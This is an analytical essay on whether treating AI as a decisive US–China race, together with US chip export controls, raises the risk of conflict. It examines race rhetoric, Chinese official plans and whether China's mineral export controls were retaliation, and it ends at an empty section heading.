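# Does treating AI as a decisive race raise the risk of US–China conflict?

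## The race claim, the chip controls and the charge against them

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Many American officials, executives and analysts believe the two countries are in a contest that one side will win for good, a view called the race framing. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Supporters see these chip controls as a way to stay ahead. Critics argue that the framing and the controls together provoke retaliation, make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on the dangers of AI, and raise the risk of war, possibly over Taiwan.

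### Terms of the dispute

The usual finishing line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A single system that could do the desk work of a lawyer, an engineer and a chemist as well as they do, and most other desk work too, would qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every cognitive task, such as a system that could settle in a week questions that would take a national laboratory decades. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. US federal agencies now use the term more broadly. Under a recent executive order, they write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency,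 notes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so an "SI semiconductor" in a federal rule is an ordinary AI chip.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A state would have one if its AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher before any of them fired. Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever do this. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who fear it could. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead before it matters much.

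Fear of such a lead could produce a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. For example, if a country builds missile defences against a small neighbour, a large rival may build more missiles because it is unsure whether its existing ones would still get through. Escalation moves a dispute to a more damaging level, as when a quarrel over export licences turns into sabotage. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to stop an imminent assault. If China struck an American data centre because the models being trained there might give the United States dominance in three years, that would be a preventive attack.

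### The chip controls since October 2022

The controls cover the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models, and the equipment for making such chips. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau justifies the controls by citing military and intelligence dangers. Its November 2026 rule gave examples that an official could worry about without believing in AGI: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

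For two years the bureau mostly expanded the rules. In October 2023 it added more types of chipmaking equipment and extended its presumption against licences for advanced chips to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 it claimed authority over more of the goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A month later, as the Biden administration left office, the bureau issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed models. The Trump administration never enforced that framework and announced its end in May 2025.

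After that, the policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, then let them resume three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). A September 2025 rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies lasted about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of the truce, a US–China trade arrangement made that autumn and extended in November 2026, in which each side suspended some controls. In January 2026 the bureau loosened the controls further by opening the stronger Nvidia H200 to case-by-case review for China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

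Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department cleared 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship, according to congressional figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far, as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). One reason was Beijing, which by August was admitting the chips only case by case, as James (2026) describes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

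Under the latest tightening of the controls, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bureau also required licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. The rule followed reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). At the end of 2026, the argument in Washington is over whether the government does enough to keep chips out of China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026).

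### The critics' argument, step by step

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued against the race claim and the chip controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. Its argument about conflict has five premises.

1. Leaders believe that the first country to reach AGI wins. Triolo finds this belief chiefly in Washington, where officials expect the winner to hold a decisive strategic advantage. Officials in Beijing know of the idea, he thinks, but have probably not worked through what it implies.
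2. Because they believe it, American officials deny China chips. Triolo traces the policy to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by restricting the hardware it runs on, and to a fashion for "choke points", technologies on which a rival depends. The early concern was misuse of AI by anyone, terrorists included. Around 2021 and 2022, he writes, it narrowed to China.
3. Denial brings retaliation and fear. By May 2025 China had answered with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, and Triolo expects suspicion to deepen as governments draw closer to their leading AI companies.
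4. Retaliation and fear raise the risk of conflict. Nobody will know quite how close the leading companies are to AGI, and a government that thinks it is losing might attack the other side's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made.
5. They also block cooperation on AI safety. No worldwide safeguards can work without China, and neither government will want to discuss slowing down in a race it fears losing.

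If all five hold, the race framing makes conflict more likely and weakens protection against the dangers of AI. Triolo proposes remedies along the same lines: a US–China channel for talks on AGI, possibly with looser controls on chips for running models as an incentive; a revival of the international safety meetings that Britain began in 2023; and a place for Chinese companies in industry safety bodies. He also argues that the controls have cost chip firms hundreds of billions of dollars and pushed China to build its own chip industry. Those claims may well be right, but they are about the policy's economic effects and don't show that it makes war more likely.

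The fourth premise depends on the third less than it appears to. Triolo calls the possible strikes on data centres "preemptive", but the strikes he describes are preventive, aimed at what a rival may soon be able to do. The motive for such a strike is the belief that AGI decides everything. A Chinese leader who held that belief could fear an American breakthrough just as much if Nvidia sold China every chip it asked for. In Triolo's Taiwan scenario, too, American progress is what alarms Beijing. On this reading, the belief is the main hazard, and lifting the chip controls would leave much of that hazard in place.

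Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. They add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could look at the same facts and each conclude that it would win. Their case against racing rests on the dangers of losing the race, of war, and of people losing control of the technology altogether, and barely depends on export policy.

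### Rhetoric, denial and rivalry

Critics tend to write as if "the race" were one thing. It is at least three, and they have different histories.

The rhetoric is what leaders and companies say about AI. For example, an executive order of January 2025 made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The policy of denial is the separate body of rules that restricts chips. The rivalry between the two states over trade, military power in the western Pacific and Taiwan underlies both and is decades older. Washington put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on its export blacklist in 2019, when AGI was a subject for specialists. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* treats the AI contest as one front in a larger struggle over whose vision of world order prevails, while warning that American controls and Chinese responses are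 having a "snowball effect".

Race rhetoric and the denial of chips to China do not always go together. Through 2025 and the first half of 2026, the Trump administration kept dominance as its stated aim while it reopened sales of the H20 and then approved sales of hundreds of thousands of better chips. Someone who wants America to win may prefer to sell, so that the world builds on American products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces new restrictions and also restates the goal of spreading American technology abroad. Denial also does not depend on the race framing, since the official reasons for it are weapons and spying.

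The distinction matters because rivalry could be causing everything else. Two states that already distrust each other will talk about races, withhold useful technology and punish each other's exporters, and a critic who sees these things rise together may blame the talk for what the distrust produced. A fair test would compare the present world with one that had the same quarrel over Taiwan and the same trade disputes, but where nobody in power thought AI would produce a permanent winner. Nobody can observe that second world, so the best available substitute is to examine the premises one at a time.

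### What could test each premise

Speeches, policy papers and lobbying records can show whether American and Chinese leaders say they believe the AI race will have a winner. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the race is so far largely an American idea. Public texts are weaker evidence of private beliefs, partly because a company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has a reason to describe its work as a national emergency.

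To test whether belief in a decisive AI race drives the denial of chips to China, we can look at the reasons officials gave and whether the rules tightened as talk of AGI spread. The first package of controls, issued in October 2022, fits that explanation poorly. It came out some weeks before ChatGPT, and Triolo himself reports that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, listed AI that autumn as just one technology alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. The loosening of controls in 2025 and 2026 also fits poorly. The AI Diffusion framework fits better because it tried to govern where advanced computing power could be built worldwide.

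Dates and official explanations in the trade record can show whether China retaliated specifically against chip controls or against tariffs and other grievances from the same months. Since January 2026, the United States has offered China chips, but Beijing has limited its own companies' purchases. This suggests that American concessions no longer stop China's drive for self-sufficiency, although years of denying it chips may have helped start that drive.

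The link to war is the hardest to test because no race to AGI has finished. Formal models can test whether a rational government would race or strike if the prize really were decisive. Past cases can show how often states have attacked to stop a rival's breakthrough, though inspectors and spy planes could find a reactor more easily than anyone can measure an AI model. Evidence about chip supply can help assess the risk of war over Taiwan. Wargames can suggest how officials might behave under pressure, although the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

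The evidence on cooperation is the diplomatic record of which talks took place, who ended them and what reasons they gave. Triolo supplies some evidence that points each way. He was in Paris in February 2025 when China presented a new network of AI safety organisations, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese refusal to engage. But he records that no leading Chinese AI company came to a safety meeting in Singapore that year, although its organisers wanted Chinese organisations involved. He says US blacklists complicate attendance at such events, which may partly explain the absence, but he concedes that the Chinese government's position was unclear.

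## Speeches, policy papers and lobbying: who says AI is a decisive race

The critics' first premise is that leaders believe the first country to reach AGI wins. American officials and executives have said so in public many times, but Chinese officials mostly haven't.

### American statements, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called AI a decisive strategic technology and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead of China.

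Aschenbrenner argued partly on safety grounds that a country with a comfortable lead could take time to check that its systems work as intended, while a country level with its rival could not. Once ahead, Washington could also bargain for international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and would then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage Americans could bear. That objection applies to any American government, however careful it is about safety. They add that the current government has shown little concern for safety.

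Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a milder plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly and keep key chips from rivals. Authoritarian states could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a stronger, AI-equipped military. Amodei presumably meant this as an offer, but officials in Beijing would more likely read it as a demand that they give up power.

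The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI in its 2024 annual report, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. According to Transformer, every background conversation Axios reporters had with senior Biden officials around the end of the administration came back to China. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of China, doubts the claim that AI confers a decisive advantage but calls it the dominant story in Washington's AI policy circles.

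The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration put the tagline "Winning the Race" on the cover of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In the plan's first line, the administration declared that the United States was racing for global dominance. But several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", defined winning as having the world run on American technology rather than China's.

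A large market share is a much smaller gain than a decisive strategic advantage. Customers can leave, and a government is unlikely to bomb a rival's data centres because the rival sells more cloud services. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, others in Washington hoped for more than market share, believing that the United States could "lock in" its advantages in chip design, cloud computing and frontier research and stay ahead permanently.

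In September 2026 Trump returned to something like the older claim. On the 12th, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown, as Roytburg reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat.

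Trump then repeated his line on social media in capital letters and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). On 29 September he told a White House audience that AI would have winners and losers and no second place, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026).

Trump did not explain in any of these remarks what the winner would get. He told the United Nations on 22 September that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In the same speech he renamed the technology "super intelligence", partly because the phrase "sounds much better", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international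 regulation of AI* (2026). He had already dismissed the existential threat from AI as a hoax. He may like the name "super intelligence" without expecting the machines that Aschenbrenner described.

The episode was awkward for Amodei because he had argued in 2024 that democracies should build AI quickly and hold their rivals back. When he asked for a slowdown two years later, the president answered with a cruder version of Amodei's earlier argument.

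### Who spread the claim, and what they asked for

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies used the story of a race with China. One of the four set out much of the history in the Transformer article, which traces the claim through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony and submissions to government, and compares it with what each speaker wanted at the time.

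In this account, the fear dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That year Altman also warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

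Other companies cited China for different purposes. In 2018, when senators questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the Pentagon, cited China in asking for larger military AI budgets. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in that period.

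By 2024, people were using the race argument mainly to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Action Plan and invoked it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has found that industry and security officials also invoke the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to argue for state support for AI.

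Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the October 2022 chip controls to a few officials whose careers overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. The first controls came out before ChatGPT, when most of Washington had never heard of AGI, but some of the people who designed them may already have had it in mind. Their careers are weak evidence of their motives, though, and Transformer dates the administration's wider concern with AGI to after ChatGPT's release.

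Many of the people who spread the race claim stood to gain from it. Aschenbrenner, for example, started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These interests don't make the claim false, and the article allows that some of these people sincerely believe it. But the pattern is suspicious because companies drew opposite conclusions from the same premise, each in line with its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Amodei says the controls are essential, and his company, Anthropic, sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Babic and Wong (2026) accuse him of stoking talk of an arms race abroad while emphasising safety at home.

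This history collects cases in which someone invoked China but doesn't compare them with lobbying campaigns that never mentioned it, so nobody can say how much the claim achieved. The writer's independence also matters, because Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded think tanks that, according to the article, helped shape Biden's policy. The writer discloses this and still criticises that network, which counts in the article's favour.

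### What Beijing says it wants

In a separate book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke gave evidence for a similar view in a 2025 article in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a large state investment in building it.

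The official plans mostly bear them out. Even the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington looks modest. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that it set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, or about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast he cites puts the Chinese market that year at $155 billion and the American one at $224 billion. A government that expected AGI to transform the world economy would presumably have set a target above the forecast for the American market.

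Later Chinese documents also focus on AI's economic uses. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, partly to raise growth and partly to cope with demographic decline. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Its economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may mean a tool with many applications rather than a machine that can outthink everyone.

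In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He adds that Beijing does not intend to slow down just because Americans are frightened of their own systems. So a government can stay out of the race to superintelligence and still refuse to stop developing AI.

China's leaders also clearly want self-sufficiency. In 2024, Xi Jinping and other Politburo members drafted a resolution that aimed, among many other things, to overcome China's dependence on foreign technology at its weakest points. Beijing's 2026 restrictions on Chinese companies' purchases of American chips are consistent with that aim. They are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, because a government in such a race would want its companies to buy every H200 they could. The leadership most likely wants to use AI throughout the economy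 and have China make the hardware, with AGI as one research goal among many.

But plans written in 2017 or 2024 don't establish what Chinese leaders think now. Rapley finds the government increasingly worried about malicious uses of AI, cybersecurity, and political and social stability. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News article headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

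Such talk is evidence against the claim that only Americans take superintelligence seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that China is racing to build it. Someone who fears superintelligence might want a treaty, and Chinese diplomats have proposed international rules for AI. But the same fear could persuade a leader that the United States must not be the only country to build it. The public record does not show which conclusion Xi would draw.

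### The case that the race is real

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, acknowledged in testimony to Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but argued that China as a whole is taking a different approach.

Critics of the race claim put too much weight on the lack of a Chinese state programme. The United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, although the commission recommended one. The American effort consists of private companies that want to build AGI and a government that wants them to win, and China has companies with the same ambition.

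Chinese AI companies are also close behind their Western rivals. In the Rhodium report, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China level in AI models with the "G7+" (the rich democracies and their partners), but well behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who doubt the race, grant in The Wire China that Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched the Western frontier. Rapley judges that Chinese models still lag but are catching up. Such close competition gives companies in both countries reason to hurry, whatever their governments write in official plans. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits.

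China may also prefer deployment because its companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in Transformer that the strategy suits the country's advantages, such as a strong industrial base and abundant data from particular sectors. If the shortage explains the strategy, making its own advanced chips in quantity might well lead China to pursue AGI in earnest. On that view, the push for domestic chips is preparation for a race that isn't yet in the official plans.

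This is the best argument on the hawks' side, and the available facts neither prove nor refute it. Chinese companies are certainly short of money. Chan cites reports that Alibaba is raising its AI spending above a planned $50 billion, and that the large American technology companies are investing about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Nothing suggests that Alibaba and its Chinese competitors together come near the American total. But shortage isn't the whole explanation. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for AGI research in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, hold that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. They would presumably still doubt the American method, which relies on ever more computing power for language models, even if China had all the chips it wanted.

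Companies are plainly racing to develop AI, and some of them are Chinese. The evidence that states are racing to reach AGI is lopsided, with many American declarations and very few Chinese ones. Rendall and colleagues also note that the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race have so far been absent. However, they warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the American claim of a race takes hold. Premature declarations of a race would then have helped to cause one.

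### Private beliefs and the causes of policy

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the two governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or their limits. Public statements can therefore overstate or understate China's pursuit of AGI. American companies may exaggerate it, and a Chinese government with a secret AGI programme would gain by talking about using AI in factories and hospitals instead.

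Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, a step Transformer calls necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI at scale. A programme small enough to hide would probably be too small to win the race. Beijing's inaction is better evidence of Chinese intentions than any plan or speech, because behaviour is harder to fake, but it could go out of date within months.

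It is harder to judge whether American rhetoric caused American policy. Under Trump, export policy did not match the rhetoric. Babic and Wong recount that in December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee.

Export policy has followed officials' beliefs about AGI more closely than their talk of a race. Key officials under Biden came to think AGI might arrive soon, and they tightened controls on chip exports. Several of Trump's advisers thought otherwise, and the administration reopened sales. This fits Triolo's account, in which belief in a decisive prize leads officials to deny China chips. But the two administrations also listened to different companies. Biden's thinking on chips was close to Anthropic's. Trump's AI appointees came from a circle of investors and firms that mostly wanted to sell American technology abroad, and Nvidia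 gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. In each administration, officials' beliefs and business ties favored the same policy, so the documents don't show how much each influenced it.

The connection is closer on regulation. When Trump turned down a slowdown in September 2026, he cited competition with China, much as Zuckerberg had before the Senate eight years earlier. But Trump might have refused anyway, since he told the United Nations that he would not stifle the technology's growth and had kept supporting new data centres while politicians in both parties backed away from them.

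## The trade record: China's mineral controls as retaliation

Triolo's third premise, that denying China chips brings retaliation, is easier to check than the first two because both governments publish dated export rules. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of about twenty minerals, and critics of the chip controls count the resulting damage among the controls' harms. The dates support the critics on the early restrictions, but the April 2025 restrictions, which closed factories, were mainly a response to tariffs.

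### What the minerals are for

Manufacturers use gallium compounds in LEDs, lasers, and chips for radar, telecoms equipment and some high-performance computers. The chips that train AI models are mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would hurt US defence suppliers well before it hurt AI companies such as OpenAI. China produced 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). No American company has produced raw gallium since 1987. Refiners get it mainly as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so a country that refines little bauxite has limited material from which to extract gallium.

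Germanium goes into fibre-optic cable, infrared lenses and the solar cells on satellites. China produced about 67 per cent of raw germanium when it first imposed controls, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* (2023). That share is rough because most producers don't publish their output (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026).

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and their most important use is in strong magnets. Manufacturers add two of them, dysprosium and terbium, to the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) estimates that China's share of refining is even higher, at more than 90 per cent. All the terbium compounds and metal that the United States imported between 2021 and 2024 came from China, according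 to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026).

Americans spend very little on these minerals. In 2025 they imported about $15 million of gallium metal, $66 million of germanium metal and dioxide, and $165 million of rare-earth compounds and metals. Nvidia made roughly ten times that total from its licensed chip sales to China in a single quarter of 2026. China therefore loses little revenue when it stops selling the minerals, even though a carmaker can't finish a car if one small magnet is missing.

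### Each Chinese step and what came before it

Most of China's mineral controls are licence requirements. An exporter tells the Ministry of Commerce who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the material, and officials approve, delay or refuse. They can tighten or relax the controls without announcing it. The table lists the main steps, each with the most recent earlier move by the United States or an ally.

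| China's step | Nearest earlier move | Gap | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 30 June 2023: the Netherlands, at American urging, restricts exports of chipmaking machines | 3 days | In force |
| 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 17 October 2023: the US widens its chip controls | 3 days | In force |
| 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and any dual-use goods to its military | 2 December 2024: the US tightens its chip controls and blacklists 140 organisations | 1 day | Sales ban on hold until 27 January 2027; military ban in force |
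| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 April 2025: the US announces tariffs on most of the world | 2 days | In force |
| 9 October 2025: licences for five more rare earths and for many foreign goods containing Chinese ones | 30 September 2025: the US extends its blacklists to affiliates | 9 days | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

A short gap between a US measure and a Chinese mineral control suggests retaliation, but Washington announced so many measures against China in these years that almost any Chinese control would have come soon after one. The content and targets of each control are better evidence of what provoked it.

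The 2023 licences look like a response to the chip controls. Beijing said they protected national security and targeted no country. That same week, though, Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told China Daily that they were only a start and that countermeasures would grow if restrictions on Chinese technology continued. Beijing acted nine months after the first American controls, as American allies began to join them, and chose two metals that matter to chipmakers. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the step as largely a warning shot, meant to show that China could hurt sensitive American supply chains without doing much harm to the world economy.

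In 2023 China also banned exports of the technology for processing and refining rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. This ban was probably not retaliation. It makes it harder for competitors to copy an industry that China dominates, which a Chinese government would have wanted with or without a dispute over chips.

The critics' best evidence is the ban of December 2024, which China announced one day after a package of American chip rules and applied only to the United States. But Chinese officials had already been preparing. New Chinese regulations on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) had taken effect on 1 December, before the American package came out. The American rules probably explain when China used its new powers and against whom better than they explain why it had them.

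In 2025 tariffs became the main provocation. On 4 February, the day Trump's first new tariffs took effect, China required export licences for tungsten and four other metals. It did the same for the seven rare earths in April, two days after he announced much larger tariffs. China's other announcements on the day of the April licences suggest that they were a response to the tariffs. It imposed a 34 per cent tariff on all American goods, matching Trump's new rate. It also barred dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) dates to that month, and put 11 more on a separate blacklist, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, instead presents the April licences as retaliation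 for American chip restrictions going back to 2022. The halt to H20 sales can't have been the cause, because the US government didn't tell Nvidia about it until 9 April, after China had announced the licences.

The older chip controls may still have contributed. By April 2025, China had been under them for two and a half years, which gave it more reason to want a way to retaliate, and it had gained experience by restricting gallium exports. But China would very likely have imposed the same rare-earth licences if a president with no interest in AI had introduced the same tariffs.

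The October 2025 package is the hardest to classify. China announced it nine days after the affiliates rule, which applied to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. That rule covered many chip companies, but also aerospace firms, shippers and others. China's reply went well beyond the rule. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the licence list, along with processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. Foreign companies would also have needed Beijing's permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Global Rift points out that the United States has long controlled foreign-made semiconductors in a similar way.

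Chinese officials also singled out advanced chips in the package. They promised case-by-case review for rare earths used to make leading-edge processors and memory, and for AI research with potential military uses. China thus linked minerals to the AI contest more openly in October than at any earlier step. However, nine days is too short to draft six detailed notices on superhard materials, batteries and foreign-made magnets. Officials must have had most of the text ready, and the affiliates rule gave them an occasion to publish it.

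China would probably have built some of this system even if Washington had never restricted chips. It passed a general export-control law in 2020, and in 2010, twelve years before the chip controls, it withheld rare earths from Japan after the Japanese coastguard detained a Chinese fishing captain. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, says the controls mainly serve China's own aims of protecting national security and preventing greater instability abroad. Zhou's account suits Beijing and appeared in a state newspaper, so the law and the Japanese episode are stronger evidence. But while a permanent licensing system fits a long-term plan, a ban on exports to the United States alone, imposed a day after Washington acted, does not.

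The critics' argument requires that belief in a decisive AI race led the US to impose chip controls, and that those controls led China to restrict mineral exports. This is most plausible for the exchanges of October 2023 and December 2024, when senior Biden officials had come to take AGI seriously. The argument is weak for China's mineral controls of July 2023, which were a response to US chip controls designed before ChatGPT, and weaker still for the 2025 exchanges over tariffs.

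### The truce and what it left in force

Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. According to Ganglani, Trump lowered tariffs, while Xi promised to crack down on fentanyl ingredients, resume buying American soybeans and pause the newest rare-earth controls. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Beijing did the same with its October package, most of which had not yet taken effect, and with its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to Americans.

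Neither side repealed anything it had suspended. Negotiators met in New York and Washington in September 2026 and agreed to a short extension. On 9 November the Chinese ministry extended its suspension of six 2025 notices to 10 January 2027. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the notices and notes that they cover specified products, equipment and technical help rather than whole industries. China also kept its April 2025 measures against the 16 and the 11 American organisations on hold. The same day, the United States extended its own suspension to 10 January 2027 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

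The suspension of China's gallium and germanium ban has a separate end date. On 24 November, three days before the suspension would have lapsed, China extended it to 27 January 2027. It also applies to a stricter review of graphite sales and to controls on antimony, which manufacturers use in flame retardants, batteries and some military equipment, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

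Several controls remain in force under the truce. China still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes anywhere in the United States. Defence contractors are therefore worse off than carmakers, even though both may need the same metal. China also still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, although by December 2025 it had begun giving selected exporters general licences so they need not apply for each shipment. Gallium and germanium still require the licences introduced in 2023. American companies can buy these two metals again, but only if Chinese officials approve the export.

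### Prices, factories and detours

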